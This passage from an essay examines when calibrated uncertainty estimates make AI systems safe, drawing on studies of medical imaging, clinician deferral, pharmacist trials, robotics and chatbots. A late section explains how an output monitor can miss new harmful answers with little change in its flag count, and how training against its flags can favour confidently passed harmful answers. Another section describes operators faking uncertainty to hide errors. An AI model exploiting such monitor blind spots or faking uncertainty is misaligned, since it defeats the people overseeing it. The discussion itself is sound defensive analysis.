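Valentin tested such a monitor on a simulated robot that drifted in a way its tracking software didn't account for. The test included 20 runs of 500 steps at each of three drift strengths. The monitor raised an alarm in no runs at the weakest drift, three at the middle one and nine at the strongest, where the median time to the first alarm in those nine runs was 143 steps. Valentin considers this suitable behavior for a safety monitor because alarms came earlier and more often as the drift grew, although the monitor missed the strongest drift in 11 of 20 runs.

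Monitoring also requires the true outcomes. In a simulation they are available immediately, but a hospital may wait months for a confirmed diagnosis, and the network could keep making mistakes in the meantime.

Another difficulty, especially for the fixed tests, is that predictions may not be independent. For example, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, predict the probability that a camera-controlled racing car will stay on track for a given number of video frames. Predictions made one frame apart cover almost the same stretch of driving, so 200 consecutive predictions contain much less information than predictions from 200 separate drives. A binomial test that treated them as independent could too easily reject a good system or pass a bad one.

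If a system fails, Valentin suggests widening all its ranges until it passes. For a linearized model, this only means multiplying the error bars by a constant. The hospital should then repeat the test on new patients, because the constant was chosen to make the model pass on the original sample.

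## When do uncertainty estimates fail to make a system safe?

The case for calibrated uncertainty can fail because a system with reliable estimates may still do harm, or because a system may be safe enough without them.

### Right on average, wrong at each hospital

Suppose a network reports 90% confidence on every scan from two hospitals, which send it equal numbers of scans. Its predictions are right 99% of the time at the first hospital and 81% of the time at the second. Overall they are right 90% of the time, so the network is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is too low at the first hospital and too high at the second. Suppose also that an error carries a loss of 100, and a referral to a specialist who is always right carries a loss of 15. The system acts on every prediction, because the expected loss at 90% confidence is only 10. The average loss from acting is 1 per scan at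 the first hospital but 19 at the second, where referral would have been better.

The developer could calibrate the model separately for each hospital, but this takes labeled cases from each one. Estimating an accuracy near 90% to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 cases. If the developer also wants to distinguish four age groups, two sexes and five scanner models, each hospital has 40 groups and needs about 5,500 cases. Some groups will be too rare to supply 140 cases. Conformal prediction, for example, needs at least 19 calibration cases in a group to give a 95% range of finite width.

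Splitting the data more finely can't completely solve the problem. Marques and Berenson (2026), in *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, cite a proof that no finite dataset can guarantee coverage for every individual input, unless the ranges include everything. As a compromise for robots that have to predict where their next move will take them, they use a decision tree to sort situations by speed, action and camera view into groups with prediction errors of similar size. A second dataset sets the range for each group. A vehicle can therefore get wider ranges for driving fast on ice, even on a road where nobody has collected data. But the calibration data must include some icy roads, and the guarantee assumes that ice is equally slippery everywhere. Marques and Berenson have tested the method only in simulation.

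Averages can also hide errors when experts disagree about the right label and developers keep only the majority's choice, as they usually do. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) created an artificial dataset with three clusters of points. In one cluster, 70% of annotators would choose one label and 30% another. After temperature scaling, the expected calibration error was 1.11% when measured against majority labels, but 9.64% against labels drawn from the annotators' actual opinions. Scaling had raised the second figure from 6.26%, and the remaining error was concentrated in the ambiguous cluster. A network calibrated in this way could be almost certain of a skin lesion diagnosis that three in ten dermatologists would dispute. The remedy requires fairly little annotation, since calibrating against one annotator's label per example worked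 as well in the paper's benchmarks as using the full range of opinions.

### Novelties that the network ignores

No method can be calibrated on every kind of unforeseen input. Suppose two possible worlds produce the same training data, but a new kind of scan always means disease in one and never does in the other. A method trained on those data gives the same probability of disease in both worlds, so it must be wrong in at least one.

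Linearized models also inherit the trained network's blind spots. The toy network had zero variance at negative inputs, which was an extreme case, and the scanner streak didn't affect the last-layer error bars.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better uncertainty methods won't make classifiers reliably detect unfamiliar inputs. A classifier learns features that separate its training classes from each other, but its training doesn't require features that separate those classes from everything else. They trained a small ResNet on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The distance between a dog's features and the training features was barely better than chance at identifying the dogs as unfamiliar (AUROC 0.537). They also gave a detector an unfair advantage by training it on the features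 of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even this detector couldn't fully separate the harder unfamiliar images from ImageNet's, so the features must have lacked some of the necessary information. Larger models reduced the problem only slowly.

In tests, a last-layer Laplace approximation became worse at detecting unfamiliar images as the number of training images grew and its posterior narrowed, until it was little better than a plain network. Last-layer error bars don't include uncertainty about the features, so more training data narrows them even for inputs far from that data.

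Two common remedies have drawbacks. Training a network to be uncertain about a chosen set of outliers lowered its accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images. Adding a class for "anything else" works only when the examples in that class resemble what the network later encounters. In one test, a network learned to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of other things. It put bottles and cans in the extra class but did not reliably put hamsters and mice there. Tim Rudner co-wrote both the paper and the CSET brief on uncertainty.

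*Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) found the same problem in medical images, where unfamiliar artifacts don't consistently raise a network's uncertainty. Methods that examine the network's features were better at finding unfamiliar images, but methods based on confidence were better at finding wrong predictions. Finding wrong predictions matters more for deferral, because referring every scan from a new machine only wastes the specialist's time if the network reads those scans correctly. Failing to detect unfamiliar images is therefore most dangerous when the network is also wrong about them, as it would be about every dog in Li and colleagues' test.

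### A test on 41,469 mammograms

An imperfect signal can still catch many errors. Researchers at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands tested this on 41,469 breast screening exams from 2003 to 2018, each with the results of standard reading by two radiologists. According to the Radiological Society of North America, in RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), their AI model gave each exam a probability of cancer and a separate uncertainty score. If the uncertainty was low, the model alone decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. If it was high, two radiologists read the exam as usual. The researchers chose the thresholds on half of the data and tested them on the other half:

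| Measure | Two radiologists | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' reading workload | 100% | 61.9% |
| Women recalled per 1,000 exams | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 exams | 6.7 | 6.6 |

The uncertainty score identified exams that the model could read well, with an AUROC for detecting cancer of 0.96 on the low-uncertainty exams and 0.87 on the rest. Cancer was about equally common in both groups, so the score wasn't just picking out healthy women. The hybrid system would have missed one cancer because the model made a confident mistake. One of the two radiologists who originally read that exam had also seen nothing wrong.

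The benefits were uneven because younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have uncertain results. The exams all came from one breast screening program, so the test doesn't show how the system would handle an unfamiliar machine. The uncertainty score was based on the entropy of an averaged probability, which doesn't isolate epistemic uncertainty.

*Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, an older study, used only a cancer score from 1 to 10 to choose which exams radiologists could skip. Skipping scores of 1 and 2 would have reduced the workload by 17% and missed 1% of the cancers that radiologists would have found. Skipping scores up to 5 would have reduced it by 47% and missed 7%. The Dutch result looks better, but we can't tell from this comparison how much the separate uncertainty score contributed, because the Dutch team also used a different AI model and a more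 typical population. In the older study, about a quarter of the exams showed cancer.

Both studies used readings that radiologists had already made, so they assume that a radiologist would read an exam the same way after learning that an AI model had abstained on it.

### What happens when the AI hands over a case

*On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians. The cases described real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. For each case, the clinicians decided whether to give antibiotics, diuretics or steroids. They judged the first three cases without AI. For the next six, one group saw a prediction for every condition, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions likely to mislead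 them.

The system chose which predictions to withhold by checking them against the known diagnoses. It withheld every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones. No real uncertainty estimate works this well, so any remaining harm came from how the clinicians responded to the missing predictions. The table covers only the conditions for which the system would withhold its prediction:

| Measure | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
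|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but left missed treatments as common as before. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though the clinicians had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. The predictions still on the screen may also have made it easier to forget the other conditions. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who hadn't used such tools before and by only 2 among those who had. Experience may therefore help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

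The difference in overall accuracy between no AI and withheld predictions could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. Everyone treated the patients without AI first, so fatigue may also have contributed. Still, the result affects when a system should refer a case. In the earlier example, where the specialist is wrong 2% of the time, the threshold was 7%. If the handover made the specialist wrong in another 7% of cases, the threshold would double to 14%.

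### When people see the uncertainty

A system can instead show its prediction together with its uncertainty and leave the decision to a person. Lester, Rowell and colleagues, in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, ran a randomized trial of this with 30 pharmacists. Each pharmacist compared photographs of pills with reference images and accepted or rejected them, 100 times with AI advice and 100 times without. For half of the pharmacists, the advice included a histogram of 50 predictions from a Bayesian network. The table shows how often the pharmacists made the right decision:

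| Situation | No AI | AI advice only | Advice with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI advises rejecting | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI advises accepting | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI advises accepting | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI advises rejecting | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All decisions | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Lester and colleagues have only thin evidence for their conclusion that displaying uncertainty protects against bad advice to accept a wrong drug. Each pharmacist saw only two such cases, so 83.3% is 25 of 30 decisions and 76.7% is 23 of 30. There is better evidence that the histogram made pharmacists more cautious. They rejected more wrong drugs, but also more right ones that the AI had advised them to accept.

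Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on how common errors are. For every 100 decisions in the trial, the histogram stopped about one wrong drug and caused about two needless rejections, which seems a good trade. But 24% of the trial's prescriptions contained the wrong drug. If the figure were 1%, and the AI's advice were always right, the same rates would mean about 117 needless rejections for each additional wrong drug caught. Pharmacists might also become less careful when errors are that rare.

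*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI model's probabilities. The model was more accurate than 78% of them, but seeing its probabilities didn't improve their diagnoses on average. Their diagnoses improved when the model was confident and got worse when it was uncertain. The extra information wouldn't have made their diagnoses worse if they had weighed the evidence correctly.

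Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI model's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of their own. Suppose a radiologist and an AI model each estimate an 80% chance of disease from the same shadow on an X-ray, when half of such patients are ill. Two independent findings of this strength would raise the probability to 94%, but because both estimates rely on the same shadow, the second adds little and the answer should stay near 80%. Because of these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues recommend giving most cases to either the AI model or a radiologist working alone. Given Jabbour and colleagues' results, a hospital might try passing cases to radiologists without mentioning the AI. That would be harder when the system withholds only one of three predictions, since the gap is visible.

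Other studies differ on how much people respond to displayed uncertainty. In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI-based auto-segmentation*, Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues gave experienced radiation oncologists a map of where an AI model was uncertain about the outlines it had drawn. The oncologists worked faster and were less likely to correct regions with low uncertainty. Leaving those regions uncorrected is useful if the outlines are accurate but dangerous if the model is confidently wrong.

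In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, by contrast, clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses barely changed with the displayed certainty, averaging 7.82 when certainty was high and 7.69 when it was low. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) were more confident when an AI system's certainty was high, but an explanation of its uncertainty changed neither their overall confidence nor their reported reliance on the system. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) warns that clinicians may ignore uncertainty information that is too complex and treat the output as simply right or wrong.

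A simpler display may work better. Conformal prediction gives people a list of possible answers that is short when the model is certain and longer when it isn't. In a randomized trial reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024), people were more accurate with these lists than with lists of a fixed length. Both kinds offer alternatives, so the gain probably came from the length showing how certain the model was. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco have registered a trial in which clinicians see AI predictions with 95% intervals, and some of the predictions are deliberately misleading.

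These studies don't support a general claim that showing uncertainty helps or hurts. The histogram made pharmacists reject more prescriptions, the deferral message led clinicians to give fewer needed treatments, and the map led oncologists to make fewer corrections. Each change could help or harm patients, depending on which errors are worse. A hospital therefore has to test the display on its own staff, as well as test the network.

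### Inputs and models designed to mislead

Calibration describes how often predictions are right when nobody chooses the inputs to defeat the system. An attacker can craft an input that produces a wrong answer with low uncertainty. An average over ordinary cases doesn't reveal this weakness because they rarely include such inputs.

The organization that runs a model can also manipulate the model's uncertainty estimates. Rabanser shows that it can use false uncertainty to hide errors or deny service while the model's accuracy stays high. For example, a lender could make its model artificially uncertain about some applicants, then refuse them a decision on grounds of caution.

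Rabanser's proposed defense combines calibration audits with cryptographic proof that the organization is running the model the auditors checked. In an audit, predictions made artificially uncertain turn out to be right much more often than their confidence implies. But the auditors need test cases from the affected group, because an average over all cases can hide miscalibration in that group. Rules that limit what a system may do are a useful backup, because an attacker can't remove them by changing a confidence score.

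### Certain about the facts, wrong about the goal

Uncertainty estimates don't make a system safe when it has the wrong goal, because they measure how likely an outcome is and not whether it is desirable. Suppose a hospital trains an AI system to shorten its waiting list, and the system predicts with 95% confidence that a confusing letter will make a patient give up their place. The prediction is calibrated, but acting on it harms the patient. CSET covers specification, the problem of giving a system the right goal, in a separate brief from the one on uncertainty.

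Calibration also does nothing to prevent misuse. It could make misuse more effective, because a fraudster would benefit from knowing which message is most likely to fool someone.

One reply is to make the system uncertain about the goal as well. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail does this with competing theories of harm, and the penalty on uncertain rewards is a simpler version. Both depend on which goals are included as candidates. If every candidate goal for the hospital's system is based only on the number of names on the waiting list, the confusing letter will score well under all of them, and the uncertainty will be low. A linearized reward model has the same problem if its training data never penalized such letters.

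### Uncertainty about the evaluators

Some Bayesian deep learning researchers complain that AI safety research concentrates on alignment, control, dangerous capabilities and misuse, and hardly mentions uncertainty. Researchers who do address it usually study whether a model's own confidence is reliable. They seldom study whether the confidence of the tools that evaluate and monitor models is reliable, even though any conclusion that a model is safe depends on those tools.

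The general complaint that alignment researchers neglect uncertainty is overstated. Hendrycks and colleagues' 2021 agenda includes calibration, and Bengio's proposals are built around a posterior. Researchers also have good reason to treat uncertainty as a separate problem from alignment, since a model with harmful aims could be perfectly calibrated.

A monitor can start missing most harmful answers with little change in the number of answers it flags. Suppose it flags 95% of harmful answers and 1% of harmless ones, and one answer in 1,000 is harmful. Out of a million answers, it flags 950 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its flags are correct. Then users find a new way to get harmful answers, and the monitor flags only 20% of these. If the new harmful answers replace the old ones and are just as common, the total number of flags falls by just 7%, from 10,940 to 10,190.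 The developer could easily overlook that drop, even though the share of harmful answers that get through has risen from 5% to 80%.

Error bars on the monitor's outputs could help by showing which answers it is unsure about, so that people can review them. However, they have the same weaknesses as error bars on any other network. The monitor's features may not capture what is new about the harmful answers. If a developer trains a model to avoid the monitor's flags, the training may favor harmful answers that the monitor confidently passes. People could occasionally review randomly chosen answers, including ones with low uncertainty, as a check that doesn't depend on the monitor's confidence.

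### Systems that people accept without error bars

People already trust some systems whose safeguards don't need a probability for each decision, and Wilson and colleagues' claim that safe adoption requires estimates of epistemic uncertainty has to account for them. Driverless airport trains run on closed tracks, which keep out most surprises. An elevator's emergency brake engages when the car moves too fast, no matter what the control system predicts.

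Engineers can sometimes prove such limits mathematically. Marques and Berenson mention two approaches from robotics: reachability analysis, which calculates every state a robot could reach, and control barrier functions, which rule out commands that would take it outside a set of safe states. These methods replace case-by-case probabilities with a bound on what can happen. The bound holds only if its assumptions are correct, such as those about how strong the wind can get or how well the equations describe the robot. The methods can also take too much computation to run while the robot is moving.

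Redundancy is another safeguard. In most organized breast screening programs in Europe, two radiologists read each mammogram. If they disagree, the case usually goes to a consensus discussion or an arbitrator, as *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* explains. Their disagreement serves as an uncertainty estimate without anyone computing one, much like the disagreement between networks in a deep ensemble.

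Human review is the usual safeguard for medical AI. Agarwal and colleagues note that approved tools for clinical decisions typically support a doctor rather than act on their own. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know", but doctors still use such software because they can overrule it.

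Combining AI with human review can also save work without error bars. *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening* simulated liver cancer screening in which radiologists rechecked the images that AI models had classified as clear. This reduced their workload by 54.5%, found cancers about as reliably as the original procedure and gave fewer false alarms. The same paper describes a breast screening program by Lauritzen and colleagues in which an AI model scored each mammogram's risk and two radiologists read every moderate-risk case. A moderate score is a sign of uncertainty, but it comes from an ordinary prediction and doesn't require a posterior over weights.

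These examples are good evidence against the strict claim that every safe system needs epistemic uncertainty estimates. They are weaker evidence against the claim that every safe system needs some case-by-case signal, since double reading and risk scores both provide one.

### Do the substitutes work for open-ended systems?

A chatbot accepts almost any question, so its developer can't limit it to familiar situations. CSET's brief argues that recognizing their limits could be especially useful for such systems, because they are very likely to encounter situations that their training and testing didn't cover. For example, soon after ChatGPT's release in 2022, a user asked it for the fastest marine mammal. It answered the peregrine falcon, then the sailfish, then the falcon again.

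Most of the other safeguards also become weaker. A proof needs a precise definition of safety. Engineers can write one for a robot's distance from a wall, but nobody has one for harmful advice. Redundancy depends on the models making different errors. If two models each miss 10% of dangerous answers independently, both miss only 1%, but if they learned the same mistakes from similar data, both could miss close to 10%. People can't review every answer from a chatbot with millions of users, but they could review the most uncertain ones, so human review may need uncertainty estimates more as a system's use grows.

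Uncertainty estimates are weaker here too. Nobody can guarantee that they are calibrated on unforeseen inputs, and methods for language models have mostly succeeded on tests with short, fixed answers. The failure of the substitutes therefore strengthens the case for better uncertainty estimates, but it doesn't show that the current ones are good enough.

Developers can still restrict what an open-ended system does, even if they can't restrict what people ask it. A bank can require a person to approve every payment that an AI agent proposes, and a hospital can let an agent read medical records without letting it change them. These limits work no matter how confident the system is, as long as people don't start approving payments automatically. But such limits don't protect a patient at home who follows a chatbot's wrong advice about a drug dose.
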